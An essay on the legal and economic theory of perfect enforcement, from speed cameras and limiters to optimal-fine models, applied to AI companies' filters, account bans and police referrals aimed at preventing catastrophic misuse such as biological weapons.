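# Perfect Prevention of Catastrophic AI Misuse and the Legal Theory of Perfect Enforcement

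## What perfect enforcement means and why AI monitoring raises it

In legal scholarship, perfect enforcement means stopping, detecting or correcting every violation of a law, or nearly every one. Police forces have never come close to it because they cannot watch everyone. Cameras, networked devices and software now bring it within reach for some laws, especially traffic and copyright law, and legal scholars have argued for about two decades over whether a society should want it. AI companies have since raised a harder case by screening what people ask of their models to stop a few uses, such as making a biological weapon, that could kill on a very large scale.

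The effect of a 50-kilometer-an-hour speed limit depends heavily on how it is enforced. The authorities can only put up a sign, or they can add an occasional patrol car. They can install a camera that photographs every speeding car and have a computer mail the owner a fine. Or they can require cars that cannot go faster than 50 on that road.

The law is the same in all four cases, but the policies are different. Suppose a man wants to drive his wife, who is in labor, to the hospital at 70. With only a sign, nothing happens to him. With a patrol, probably nothing happens either, and an officer who does stop him can wave him on. With a camera, he is fined after he has reached the hospital, and he can contest the ticket. With a limiter in the car, he arrives later and has no one to ask for an exception.

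The people who set a speed limit do not necessarily expect everyone to obey it. Where no statute fixes the limit, authorities often set it so that about 15 percent of drivers will exceed it, according to *Ideal Enforcement* (Smith, Michael and Ehsani, 2022), a paper on traffic law and automation. A camera that caught all of those drivers would be enforcing a limit designed for partial obedience. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) extends the point to law in general, arguing that legislators wrote many rules on the unspoken assumption that officials would apply them with leniency and discretion. For this reason, *Ideal Enforcement* separates perfect enforcement, which is complete and absolute, from ideal enforcement, which is whatever amount is best for society. It also points out that what counts as "every violation" is unclear, since a motorist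 who speeds for two separate 20-minute stretches within an hour could be counted as committing one offense, two or forty.

### Prevention, surveillance and correction

Perfect enforcement in the broad sense includes both the camera and the limiter, so narrower terms are needed. *Perfect Enforcement Of Law* (Mulligan, 2008) distinguishes perfect prevention, perfect surveillance and perfect correction.

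Perfect prevention makes the forbidden act impossible. Examples include the speed limiter and a music player that cannot copy a protected song.

Perfect surveillance leaves the act possible but detects it every time, so that punishment can follow. *Imagining Perfect Surveillance* describes an imaginary technology, "the Watcher", that immediately and without error reports the perpetrator of nearly every crime. Red-light cameras are a modest real version, and they can automate all three stages that Hartzog and colleagues identify in such systems, which are surveillance, analysis and action. The camera records the car, software looks up the license plate to find the owner's address, and a machine prints and mails the ticket.

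Perfect correction undoes a violation or removes its gains after the fact. Zittrain (2008) gives an example in *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement*. In 2006 a court in Marshall, Texas, found that the satellite company EchoStar had infringed a patent of TiVo, a maker of digital video recorders. The court ordered EchoStar to disable the recording function in all but 192,708 of the infringing boxes. Millions of these boxes were already in people's homes, but they regularly contacted EchoStar for software updates, so the company could have disabled the function remotely. The order was on hold pending an appeal when Zittrain wrote. His types of perfect enforcement (preemption, specific injunction and surveillance) closely match Mulligan's.

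Other writers use only two categories. Custers (2023), in *The right to break the law?*, divides the field into surveillance, such as speed cameras, and "technoregulation", in which a thing's design enforces the rule without a human enforcer. His example of the latter is the speed bump, which he says makes speeding physically impossible. That is a little too strong, because a driver willing to damage the car can still take a speed bump at 60. Zittrain says speed bumps work because people would rather slow down than damage their cars. Much of what people call prevention likewise makes an act costly or awkward, which is enough to stop nearly everyone.

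### Enforcement slack

Enforcement slack is the gap between what the law forbids and what the authorities in practice stop or punish. The tax scholars Shu-Yi Oei and Diane Ring have written the closest treatment of it. They call such gaps "fall-short spaces" in a 2019 draft, *Falling Short in the Data Age*, and return to the subject in a 2021 article, *"Slack" in the Data Age*. In their example, a person who steals a pumpkin from a neighbor's porch may escape punishment because nobody notices the theft, or because the police notice and let it go. Either outcome may be due to luck (no patrol happened to pass), policy (the department sends its officers elsewhere) or something in between, such as a shared sense that pumpkins are not worth an arrest.

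Oei and Ring distinguish slack from leniency written into the law, such as lighter penalties for lesser offenses or the tax rules that relieve an innocent spouse of liability for the other's fraud. Slack is informal and often unplanned. But engineers can build some tolerance into a machine. Red-light cameras often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds after the light changes, according to Hartzog and colleagues.

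New data reduces the two sources of slack differently. A street full of cameras removes most of the chance that a theft goes unseen. An officer can still ignore the theft, although Oei and Ring expect that freedom to shrink too once the public can see what the police decline to pursue. Scholars disagree about whether any of this slack deserves protection. One argument for protecting it is that lawbreaking sometimes shows that a law is bad.

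### Impossibility structures

The law professor Michael Rich calls perfect prevention by government an "impossibility structure", meaning a mandate that makes a class of crime practically impossible for everyone. In *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (2013), he gives it three defining characteristics.

Perfect enforcement is government action, which excludes private precautions such as homeowners' locks and banks' vault guards. Rich draws this line partly because government measures are subject to constitutional limits and raise sharper worries about autonomy, privacy and bodily integrity. Another reason is that mandates work better than voluntary effort. Many homeowners might put bars on their windows if asked, but some would refuse.

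An impossibility structure makes an act practically impossible, not merely unwise, which Rich summarizes as the difference between "can't" and "shouldn't". He disagrees with those who group cameras and limiters together, and he faults Mulligan for naming three kinds of perfect enforcement without considering them separately. A red-light camera, however reliable, is ordinary deterrence because the driver can still run the light and will be punished for it. An impossibility structure would be a required device in every car that senses the red light and applies the brakes.

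Perfect prevention applies to everyone, without a finding about any individual. Courts order convicted drunk drivers to install ignition locks that test their breath, and the conviction justifies the burden. A rule that put such a lock in every new car would need a different justification. A structure may burden some groups far more than others, since only a person with a felony conviction, for example, can commit the crime of being a felon with a gun. Rich still counts it as perfect prevention as long as it singles nobody out as a likely offender.

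Danny Rosenthal, whom Rich cites, does not accept that this is a distinct category. He regards digital prevention as a more effective version of the physical obstacles that governments have long used, such as the steering-column lock that makes a car harder to steal. The speed bump suggests that he is partly right that the difference is one of degree. Rich replies that older obstacles work by persuading a rational offender that the crime is not worth the trouble, whereas an impossibility structure works without persuading anyone. That seems right for a perfect structure, but the difference is smaller for an imperfect one, because a person who knows a way around it again weighs the trouble against the reward.

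### What AI companies do

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause mass casualties or comparable damage, for example with a biological weapon. This excludes accidents and harm that an AI system does without anyone intending it. A misuse filter is a system, usually a classifier (an AI model trained to sort text into categories), that checks requests and answers as they happen and blocks those it scores as dangerous. Someone who asks how to make a virus spread more easily between people may get a refusal, or an answer that breaks off partway, even if the company had not suspected them of anything beforehand. Of the measures AI companies use, the filter is most like the speed limiter, although determined users sometimes get past it.

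Account review is slower and covers a person's conduct over time. After a series of blocked requests or a worrying pattern across several conversations, staff or further software examine the account, and the company can then dismiss the concern, warn the user, or suspend or ban the account. In a police referral, the company goes further and voluntarily reports the user to law enforcement, without a warrant or court order. Smith and colleagues anticipated the same choices for companies that control cars, which could prevent speeding through the car's software, report it to the police, or penalize it by banning the driver from the service.

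Only some of the tools on Mulligan's list help against a catastrophe. A court can order a recording deleted from a million boxes, but nobody can recall a pathogen that has begun to spread, so correction is almost useless. Surveillance helps only if it reveals the plan in time to stop it. That leaves prevention and the surveillance that supports it, which is why the companies' efforts push toward the most restrictive form of perfect enforcement.

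A misuse filter also differs from automated law enforcement because it enforces a company's usage policy rather than a law. Hartzog and colleagues define automated law enforcement as a computer system that takes in data from unattended sensors, determines by algorithm that a crime has occurred or is about to occur, and then responds. An AI company's monitoring closely resembles this, but the company blocks a question about how a toxin works under its own policy, even though asking it is usually no crime. The worry about speed cameras is that they will close the gap between the law and practice, whereas a misuse filter can also block conduct that no legislature has forbidden.

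### Private rules and public mandates

A misuse filter fits Rich's criteria in that it aims to make an act impossible and applies to everyone who uses the model. It may frustrate biologists far more often than lawyers, but it involves no finding about any of them as long as it responds to what people ask and not to who they are. Bans and referrals do rest on a judgment about one user, though the company makes that judgment, not a court. The government mostly has no part in any of these measures, so they are private precautions, closer in form to the bank's vault than to the mandatory brake.

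The absence matters because constitutional limits on the state do not ordinarily bind a company that declines to answer a question. One company's filter also covers only that company's models, so a person it blocks can try a competitor. But private control is not clearly milder for users. Custers observes that companies bypass the legislature when they write rules into their technology, and that users must take or leave the terms. He also describes how companies come to take on enforcement. Automated systems produce more warnings than the police can follow up (officers often switch off license-plate readers for this reason), and a platform that can see offenders whom nobody pursues may decide to block them itself.

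A legal mandate would supply the missing feature of an impossibility structure. The clearest example is a statute requiring every provider of powerful models to block help with biological weapons. An indirect rule would also qualify. Rich imagines a government that tries to cap the speed of cars by withholding funding or other benefits from carmakers that don't fit a limiter, and he counts this as an impossibility structure too. By the same reasoning, a government that bought AI services only from companies with approved filters might have created one. A duty merely to report suspicious users would not qualify, because it would leave the act possible. Informal pressure is harder to classify. Zittrain recounts that Skype's distribution partner in China agreed to censor terms such as "Dalai Lama" in text messages. The code alone would not show whether a business or a government had decided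 to impose such a filter.

Governments may therefore find it easy to make private filters mandatory, since companies already run them. Zittrain made this argument about what he called tethered appliances, devices that stay connected to their makers and that only their makers can change. He argued that a government could control what people do with these devices by regulating only a few private intermediaries. An AI model that people reach through a company's servers is tethered in this sense. A model that anyone can download and run is more like the personal computer in Zittrain's account, where a regulator must accept much less complete enforcement or go after individuals.

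Scholars based most of the case for slack on offenses like speeding and illegal copying, where one more violation does little harm. Their reasons may not hold when a single miss could kill millions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that some technologies could make devastation almost certain unless policing becomes far stronger than it is now. Lawyers had already noticed the general problem. Rich notes that much of society wants the gravest crimes prevented almost whatever it takes, while many of the same people feel that a speeding driver deserves a chance of getting away with it. In *(Im)Perfect Enforcement* (2010), Calo compares preventing murder with a New York scheme to stop the theft of trash cans by bolting them to the sidewalk, and asks whether a society able to "switch off murder" would choose not to.

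Unlike such a switch, a misuse filter acts long before any killing, on questions and answers, and it has to predict what they will be used for. A false positive is a lawful or harmless act that a system wrongly flags or blocks. Zittrain reports one from a US-sponsored service meant to help Iranians get around their government's censorship. To keep out pornography, the service blocked any address containing "ass", including usembassy.state.gov. The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly dangerous, before any test is applied. For catastrophic misuse it is presumably tiny, since students, doctors and curious people ask about viruses every day and hardly any of them want to start a pandemic.

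## Economic models of how much enforcement is worth having

Law enforcement costs money, so economists study how much of it a society should buy. For an offense like speeding, they usually recommend much less than perfect enforcement. Catching the last few offenders can cost more than the harm they do, and some offenses benefit the offender more than they harm everyone else. Both reasons are much weaker for an act that could kill millions.

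The modern theory dates from a 1968 article by the economist Gary Becker, reprinted in a later collection as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974). Becker assumed that people commit a crime when they expect to gain more from it than from anything else they could do with their time and money. In his view, criminals have the same basic motives as other people but face different costs and benefits. He then worked out how much a government should spend on preventing crime or, in his words, "how many offenses should be permitted".

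Becker adds up three losses: the harm that offenses do, less whatever the offenders gain; the cost of police and courts; and the loss from the punishments themselves. This last loss is about zero for fines, since the money only changes hands, but large for prison, which hurts the prisoner and costs the taxpayer. The best policy is the mix of detection and punishment that makes the total smallest. A government that cared only about deterrence could push the chance of conviction close to 1 and set every penalty above the gain from the crime, but Becker pointed out that this might cost more than the harm it prevented.

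Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, give the model a simpler form. A person who is indifferent to risk offends when

g > pf

where g is the person's gain, p is the chance of getting caught and f is the fine. The product pf is the expected fine, so a 10 percent chance of paying 500 deters as well as a certain fine of 50. If each offense does harm h to other people, the right fine is h/p, a rule that goes back to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. The expected fine then equals the harm, and people commit only those offenses that are worth more to them than they cost others. Society's net benefit is the sum of g − h over everyone who offends, minus the cost of enforcement.

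### A worked example with speeding drivers

Suppose that 1,000 drivers use a road and that their gains from speeding are spread evenly from 0, for a driver in no hurry, to 200, for one about to miss a flight. Each driver who speeds causes an expected harm of 100 from crashes. The fine is 500. Enforcement costs 100,000 times p, the probability of detection, so each percentage point of detection costs 1,000.

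| Chance of getting caught | Expected fine | Drivers who speed | Drivers' gains | Harm to others | Enforcement cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 12% | 60 | 700 | 91,000 | 70,000 | 12,000 | 9,000 |
| 20% | 100 | 500 | 75,000 | 50,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| 40% | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40,000 | −40,000 |

The best policy is to catch 12 percent of speeders, which leaves 70 percent of drivers speeding. Each additional percentage point of detection costs 1,000 and raises the expected fine by 5, which deters another 25 drivers. When the expected fine is near zero, those 25 have almost nothing to gain by speeding, so stopping them saves society nearly 100 each, or nearly 2,500 in all. When the expected fine is 60, the next 25 drivers to slow down give up gains of about 60 each, so stopping them saves only about 40 each, or 1,000 in all,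 which equals the cost of the extra detection. If x is the expected fine, then 5(200 − x) drivers speed, enforcement costs 200x, and the net benefit is 300x − 2.5x², which is highest at x = 60.

The 70 percent figure depends on the invented numbers, but the speeders fall into two groups that matter for the rest of the argument. About 500 of the 700 gain more than the 100 of harm they do, so society is better off if they speed. The other 200 gain between 60 and 100. Society would be better off if they didn't speed, but the patrols needed to stop them would cost more than they would save.

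Polinsky and Shavell first proved in 1984 that some underdeterrence of this kind is best when the penalty is a fine and offenders are indifferent to risk. If the expected fine equaled the harm, a government could always gain by cutting detection slightly. It would save money on police, and society would lose almost nothing because the few people who then started to offend would gain almost as much as the harm they did. With prison, however, the best sentence may deter too little or too much, because a longer sentence saves the cost of jailing the people it deters but raises the cost of punishing everyone who still offends.

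### Why the penalty cannot simply go up

In this example, the government could spend less on enforcement by raising the fine. With a fine of 5,000, a 1.2 percent chance of getting caught would produce the same expected fine of 60, and enforcement would cost 1,200 instead of 12,000. Becker recognized that if people are neutral or averse to risk, his model implies that a government should catch very few offenders and punish them very harshly.

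Pushing detection toward zero and relying on very large fines has several problems. Many offenders could not pay. Becker noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment looks excessive. He also cited evidence that crime responds more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the sentence. In his model, that means offenders like risk, and the case for near-zero detection then fails.

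*The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler 1974), an essay that the economist George Stigler first published in 1970, gives a further reason. Harsh penalties for small offenses leave little room for harsher penalties for worse ones. A thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. If the law executes people for minor assaults as well as for murder, an attacker has no legal reason to stop short of killing. Stigler used the term "marginal deterrence" for the extra discouragement that the law attaches to the worse of two crimes.

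Shavell's *Specific Versus General Enforcement of Law* (1989) reaches a similar scale of penalties by a different argument. A patrol officer who looks for speeders will also notice drunk drivers and stolen cars, so the same budget determines the chance of detecting all three. When enforcement is general, penalties should be low for minor acts, rise with the harm, and become extreme only for the worst acts. AI monitoring could also be general. A system that reads every conversation for signs of a weapons plot could look for tax evasion at little extra cost, which would remove the expense that now protects small offenders.

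### When detection costs almost nothing

Cameras and software cut the cost of raising p. If enforcement cost 50,000 times p in the example, the best expected fine would be 80, and 600 drivers would speed. If it cost 10,000 times p, the best expected fine would be 96, and 520 would speed. If enforcement were free, the best expected fine would be 100, equal to the harm, and 500 drivers would still speed.

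So free detection removes only part of the slack. It ends the case for tolerating the 200 drivers whom patrols were too expensive to stop, but not for tolerating the 500 whose trips are worth more than the harm. (How far real cameras change driving is a separate, empirical question.)

If detection were free, a government could catch one speeder in five and fine each 500, or catch every speeder and fine each 100. The expected fine is the same, but people who dislike risk would prefer the certain 100. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the best policy for such people is to detect every offense and set the fine equal to the harm.

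Fines should therefore fall when cameras replace patrols. Suppose a city caught every speeder at no cost but kept the old fine of 500. Nobody would speed, which would avoid 100,000 of harm but also eliminate 100,000 of gains, so the net benefit would be zero, the same as with no enforcement. The right fine, 100, would produce a net benefit of 25,000, because people with a strong enough reason to speed, such as the man driving his wife to the hospital, could still do so and pay the fine. A free speed limiter in every car would also have a net benefit of zero on these numbers, because it would stop the 500 justified trips along with the rest.

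An exemption for good reasons could achieve the same result as a moderate fine. Polinsky and Shavell show that a rule punishing only those whose gain falls below a set threshold can produce ideal behavior, even with a very large fine, because people with strong reasons owe nothing. But applying this rule requires finding out what each person stood to gain. A camera can measure a car's speed but not the driver's reason for hurrying. A fine equal to the harm avoids this problem because drivers already know what they stand to gain and can weigh it against the fine themselves.

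All of this assumes that some offenses are worth committing. Becker noted that if every offense did more harm than good, and enforcement were free, the best number of offenses would be zero. In the speeding example, the best number can be zero even with the original, expensive patrols. The best expected fine is the harm from each offense minus 40, up to a maximum of 200, which deters everyone. Once each offense does 240 or more of harm, enough patrols to stop all speeding are worth paying for. Stigler reached the same conclusion without algebra. He thought complete enforcement would be enormously expensive, and that societies would approach such spending only for crimes "of enormous importance".

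### Preventing the act or punishing it

Becker's model concerns punishment, but a government can also stop people from acting. *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell, 1993) classifies methods of enforcement partly by when someone intervenes, and a later book chapter, *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003), develops the comparison further. A government can prevent an act, for example by fencing off a reservoir so that nobody can pollute it. It can punish an act whether or not harm follows, for example by fining a hotel for having no sprinklers. Or it can intervene only after harm occurs, for example by making the hotel pay for the damage from a fire.

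Shavell's numerical example shows how much an offender must have to lose for each method to work. An act gives someone a benefit of 50 and has a 10 percent chance of causing harm of 1,000, so its expected harm is 100 and society would rather he didn't do it. If the law punishes only actual harm, he must have at least 500 to lose before the threat deters him, because 10 percent of 500 is 50. If the law imposes a sure penalty for the act, he needs only 50 to lose, and a barrier works even if he has nothing.

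Punishment after the fact therefore deters least when the harm is very large. A nuclear accident could injure tens of thousands of people and cause damage far exceeding the plant owner's wealth, so the threat of a lawsuit gives the owner too little reason to prevent it. Shavell uses this to explain why governments inspect such plants instead of waiting to sue. Similarly, an AI company whose model helped someone start a pandemic could pay for at most a small fraction of the damage, which is an economic argument for legal duties that apply before any harm occurs.

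Prison extends the range of penalties, but in the model the largest available threat is a life sentence. A person who values the crime more than he fears that sentence will commit it even if he is sure to be caught. The clearest example is a murderer who expects to die in the attack. The threat of punishment would not deter him, even if perfect surveillance were certain to identify him.

However, deterrence can still work when the potential harm is very large. A decision to offend depends on the gain and the expected penalty, so a moderate sentence can deter someone with a weak motive from even a terrible crime. But the greater the harm, the more each person who is not deterred matters. Suppose a penalty deters 999 of 1,000 people who would otherwise commit a crime. The one who remains hardly matters if the crime is shoplifting, but if it is releasing a pathogen, that person may matter more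 than all the others and is likely to be someone whom no penalty would have deterred. This seems to me the strongest economic reason to prefer prevention for catastrophes.

Shavell's framework also considers cost and information. A fence around a reservoir is cheaper than a ring of guards. For driving, prevention is the more expensive option. Shavell's example is a police officer in every passenger seat, which he calls absurdly expensive. Software has made prevention cheaper. A speed limiter replaces part of what the officer would do for the price of a component, and a misuse filter processes more requests in an hour than a human staff could read in years.

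Still, the less the authorities know about how dangerous an act is, compared with the person doing it, the later they should step in. Shavell gives the example of guns. If the state cannot tell who will threaten someone, it may do better to punish those who brandish a weapon than to stop everyone from carrying one. A question about a virus is more like the carried gun than the fenced reservoir, because most people who ask one mean no harm.

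Shavell observes that safety regulators handle this problem by ruling only on what they can judge with fair confidence. They require hotels to have sprinklers but leave details such as how much wood a hotel keeps in its basement to the threat of lawsuits. The same approach to AI favors filters that block a narrow set of plainly dangerous kinds of help. But lawsuits are a weaker fallback for AI than for hotels, since a lawsuit after a pandemic would come too late and recover too little.

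### Whose gains and losses count

In the speeding example, allowing some offenses is the best policy mainly because the drivers' gains count as gains to society. If those gains are excluded, the total loss is the harm plus the cost of enforcement. That total is 100,000 with no enforcement, 82,000 at 12 percent detection, and 40,000 at 40 percent detection, where nobody speeds. Complete deterrence is then the best policy, even with expensive patrols.

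Stigler objected to counting offenders' gains, and doubted that society places any positive value on what a murderer or an arsonist gets from the crime. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge the objection and accept that excluding the gains would push their results toward greater, possibly complete, deterrence. It is reasonable to count the gains of a driver speeding to a hospital but not those of someone planning a massacre. Even if the latter were counted, the harm to the victims is so much larger that no plausible figure would change the answer.

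The gains that matter for a misuse filter belong to people who have done nothing wrong. Stigler counted the punishment of innocent people among the costs of enforcement, and argued that the government should reimburse the legal expenses of anyone it charges and fails to convict. The legal economist Louis Kaplow adds that the prospect of sanctions discourages desirable behavior as well as harmful acts. A biologist who gets a refusal, or who stops asking, suffers a loss of this kind, which the simple model leaves out.

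Suppose, using invented numbers, that a filter lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion by 1 in 10,000. That is worth $100 million a year. If each wrongly blocked question costs its user $5, the filter could block 20 million harmless questions a year before it did more harm than good. If it lowers the chance by only 1 in 10 million, the figure drops to 20,000. The economic case for a strict filter therefore depends on how much it lowers the chance of catastrophe, which nobody has measured well and which is the least certain number in the calculation.

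### When the law has the harm wrong

The models take h as given, but a legislature or an agency has to estimate it, and when detection is cheap, officials can fully enforce that estimate even if it is wrong. Suppose that speeding on the example road does 20 of harm instead of 100, because the limit was set when there was a school nearby. With patrols, officials who believe the harm is 100 set the expected fine at 60. With free detection, they raise it to 100. They save the 12,000 they spent on patrols, but they also deter 200 more drivers, for whom speeding was worth 80 on average and did only 20 of harm. The resulting loss is 12,000, which exactly cancels the saving.

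Costly enforcement also gives a society a way to correct such mistakes. Stigler noted that legislators find it easier to adjust an agency's budget than to amend a statute, and he thought it desirable that they could use the budget to express a changed opinion. If the public decides that ordinary speeding is not very serious, an appropriations committee can cut the money for patrols, and the police will concentrate on the worst drivers. If cameras enforced the speed limit for almost nothing, budget cuts would have little effect, and the legislature would have to change the law itself.

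### The enforcer's own incentives

Stigler did not believe that real agencies behave like the enforcer in the basic model, a neutral official who spends the right amount and stops. They do not fully count the costs they impose on others, and they have reason to pursue many easy cases to improve their record. He cited the US Federal Trade Commission, which in fiscal 1966 inspected 12,625 plants for mislabeled furs and textiles and settled 213 cases, at a cost of $1,272,000 plus overhead. Those figures show how active the agency was, but not whether it should have been larger or smaller. An AI company that publishes how many requests it blocked provides much the same kind of evidence.

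Stigler judged enforcement by whether one more dollar spent on it would prevent at least a dollar of loss. The US Secret Service reported that counterfeit money cost the public about $1.66 million in fiscal 1967, and Stigler guessed that the agency spent perhaps half of its $17 million budget on fighting counterfeiters. By that guess, it spent about five times the loss, but this doesn't show that the spending was wasteful, because the loss might have been far greater without it. Judging whether enforcement is worthwhile is even harder for catastrophes, because the hoped-for number of attacks is zero and a useless filter could have the same record as an excellent one.

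Enforcers can also be dishonest. Becker and Stigler (1974) took up this problem in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, and Polinsky and Shavell treat it as an extension of the basic theory. Economists can add bribes and false charges to the costs of enforcement without much trouble, but it is much harder to put a monetary value on the risk that a government will use a system built to stop pandemics against its political opponents.

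## Legal arguments for leaving room to break the law

Cheap detection removes part of the economic case for leaving room to break the law, but legal scholars have other reasons that would hold even if enforcement cost nothing. Some think lawbreaking exposes bad laws. Others point out that legislators write rules more broadly than they expect anyone to apply them, that officials need room for mercy, or that the public tolerates certain rules only because the police seldom enforce them.

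### Lawbreaking as a source of legal change

Custers notes that Dutch legislators amend an existing law every five years on average, and that the laws they have abolished lasted about 25 years. He compares this process to evolution. Mutation and sexual reproduction produce individuals that differ slightly, and those best suited to their surroundings leave the most offspring. In a legal system, the variation comes from people who break a rule and from police, prosecutors and judges who decline to apply it. Legislators and courts then see what happens and keep the rule, rewrite it or drop it. A species with little genetic variation copes badly with change. Custers likewise expects that if nobody can deviate from a legal system's rules, they will go out of date and the public will stop regarding them as fair.

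His example is blasphemy, which prosecutors in many Western countries stopped charging in the 1970s and 1980s. A number of those countries, including Canada and Denmark, have since repealed the offense. The example only partly fits the analogy, because officials changed their behavior more than blasphemers did, and repeal confirmed a change of mind that had already happened.

Same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana were once illegal and, in most people's eyes, immoral. Many people came to accept them before the law changed. In *AI Surveillance and Social Progress*, a July 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, the security researcher Bruce Schneier and the legal scholar Jon Penney argue from these examples that the change required a counterculture that could experiment in spite of the law. They fear AI systems that detect every jaywalker and issue the fine on the spot, because people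 who know they are being monitored will not risk experimenting.

Thomas's 2024 law review essay, *Does the State Have an Obligation Not to Enforce the Law?*, suggests how experiments in breaking the law worked. People who used marijuana and got away with it could judge for themselves whether it was as harmful as they had heard. Where the police ignored sodomy laws, gay couples could live together openly enough for their neighbors to get used to them. Support for legal recreational marijuana rose from 12 percent of Americans in 1969 to more than half by 2017. Thomas adds that this freedom was unequal. Attitudes to drugs changed most among college-educated white people, who could break the law with little risk, while courts kept convicting young Black men disproportionately.

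Lawbreaking came before reform in these histories, but we can't tell from them how long reform would have taken without it. Schneier and Penney therefore overstate the case when they write that chilling such experiments would make social progress impossible.

Perfect surveillance and perfect prevention would interfere with legal change in different ways. Martin Luther King Jr. held that a person who breaks an unjust law should do so openly and accept the penalty. Surveillance would still allow this, but it would deter people who depend on secrecy, such as a gay couple in a state with a sodomy law. Perfect prevention would make both open and secret lawbreaking impossible. Calo mentions Thoreau, who could not have refused to pay a tax if the government had deducted it from his paycheck.

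Some violations also do immediate good, whether or not the law later changes. Whistleblowing is one example, and von Ungern-Sternberg (2025) says in *Automated law enforcement* that societies must not prevent it. Software that kept every confidential document inside a company would also stop employees from releasing documents that show fraud.

Many would say that the rule of law obliges people who dislike a law to campaign against it instead of breaking it. Custers replies that the procedure for changing a law can be as unfair as the law itself. Black South Africans under apartheid, for example, could not vote out the laws that segregated them, and groups in that position often need some disobedience to get their complaints onto the political agenda. The objection is stronger in a working democracy, where voters can also learn from other places. In *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service,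 and Perfect Enforcement*, Zittrain expects that if governments could enforce their bans perfectly, the main protection against a mistaken ban would be that some other country had not adopted it.

Custers calls a right to break the law an oxymoron, and he thinks that most deviations, like most mutations, do no good. He would let officials decide whether to enforce a rule, but require them to explain when they don't. He accepts that society may pick out some rules for unconditional compliance, and the ban on mass killing must be the first of them. A deliberate pandemic would not teach anyone that the ban had been too strict. But the argument for leaving room to break rules still applies to those a company writes to prevent a pandemic. If a company mistakenly has its model refuse all questions about some family of viruses, the rule will also block the biologists who could show that it is a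 mistake.

### Rules written for partial enforcement

Courts can order the destruction of goods that infringe intellectual property rights. In the past this usually meant raids on warehouses and distribution centers. Nobody went from house to house collecting bootleg concert recordings or fake Rolexes, so it hardly mattered whether the power extended to private homes. The order to disable EchoStar's video recorders extended it to homes. In a similar case in 2001, a US court ordered AOL to keep users from completing an online session until an update had removed a disputed music player from their AOL software. Zittrain concludes that if only the cost of enforcement has kept a legal rule narrow, the rule can reach further as that cost falls, without any legislature voting to extend it.

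Copyright also shows why the people a rule protects may not want it fully enforced. Under a 1998 US law, a site that hosts other people's files is safe from copyright claims as long as it promptly removes infringing material once the owner complains. An owner who finds a film clip on YouTube can wait to see whether it helps or hurts sales. The legal scholar Tim Wu calls such cases "tolerated uses". If a film company's staff disagree about the clips, the company cannot give even temporary permission, because that would make the copying lawful, but it can hold off complaining. A filter that blocked every clip on upload would remove that choice. Film companies have misjudged their interests before, when they opposed the video recorder, which later earned them a great deal from rentals.

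Lawmakers could rewrite a law that covers more than they intended. *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance* (Günther, 2026) discusses an extreme version of this idea from Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett. With enough data, a government could replace a general speed limit with a "microdirective", such as a limit of 51.2 miles per hour for a driver with twelve years' experience on a rainy Tuesday at 3:27 p.m. If the rule fits each case exactly, officers never need to overlook a violation.

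Thomas doubts that better drafting would remove the need for slack in enforcement. He imagines Core City, which has a short list of serious crimes and enforces it to the maximum, and Broad Society, which has many overlapping laws and enforces them selectively. He prefers Broad Society. A separate domestic violence law, for example, condemns something that a general assault law does not single out. Old laws also become useful when circumstances change, as when American lawyers used a statute against foreign bribery to protect human rights. He admits that someone could reasonably want Core City's short list along with Broad Society's restraint. Broad Society's weakness is that its officials can find an offense to charge almost anyone with and can choose whom to pursue.

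Another reply is that enforcement will stay imperfect anyway. A reviewer on Technology Liberation Front, a technology policy blog, accused Zittrain of posing a false choice, because locked-down appliances can coexist with open devices. This is reassuring for copyright, since a person whose music player won't copy a song can use a computer instead. Downloadable AI models similarly let people avoid a company's filter, but this helps would-be poisoners as well as biologists.

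Full enforcement would not change what the laws against biological weapons mean, because nobody drafted them expecting that a few people would build such weapons. Zittrain himself lists nuclear weapon designs, along with child abuse images and leaked medical records, as material that it would be ideal to eliminate completely. The problem arises when engineers turn a narrow prohibition into software, because a filter cannot observe an intention to kill. It responds to topics and phrasing that go with one, so its rule is broader than the prohibition, which lawyers call overbreadth. Zittrain describes an extreme case, an Australian web host that deleted all of its clients' multimedia files every night unless the clients had given assurances about copyright beforehand.

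### Mercy and context

Hartzog and colleagues quote Plato, who wrote in the *Statesman* that no law can lay down what is best for everyone, because people and their actions differ and human affairs never stay still. In response, they propose deliberately conserving inefficiency. If a police department automates surveillance, analysis or action, it should keep or add a corresponding amount of inefficiency and indeterminacy elsewhere in the process. Inefficiency means each case takes somebody time and effort, which forces the authorities to set priorities. Indeterminacy means the outcome does not follow automatically from the data. For example, a department with automatic cameras would have people review what the cameras flag. If software determines guilt, a person would check its decisions, and if the penalty is automatic too, people would hear the appeals.

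Legal limits, such as the authorization police need before they tap a phone, and public countermeasures, such as masks that defeat facial recognition, can also make enforcement inefficient. Hartzog and colleagues would explicitly permit some countermeasures.

Their best example of human review is Steve Silva, a police officer in Modesto, California, who checked every case from the city's red-light cameras. He usually had about 40 each morning, which took him a few hours, and he rejected about 20 percent. He did so because the photograph was poor, he could not identify the driver, a large vehicle blocked the view of the line, or the case was too close. Silva was correcting errors and giving drivers the benefit of the doubt, not forgiving people who had clearly run the light. He could not have learned from a photograph that a passenger was in labor. His work is good evidence for having people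 check a machine's accuracy, but weaker evidence for relying on them to show mercy.

Iowa City went much further, drafting an ordinance that barred automatic traffic surveillance unless an officer was at the scene, saw the violation and issued the ticket in person. This preserves all of the officer's discretion but loses nearly all of the savings from automation. A human reviewer may also fail to exercise judgment. Hartzog and colleagues cite law professor Danielle Citron on "automation bias", people's tendency to rely on automated decisions even when they suspect a malfunction.

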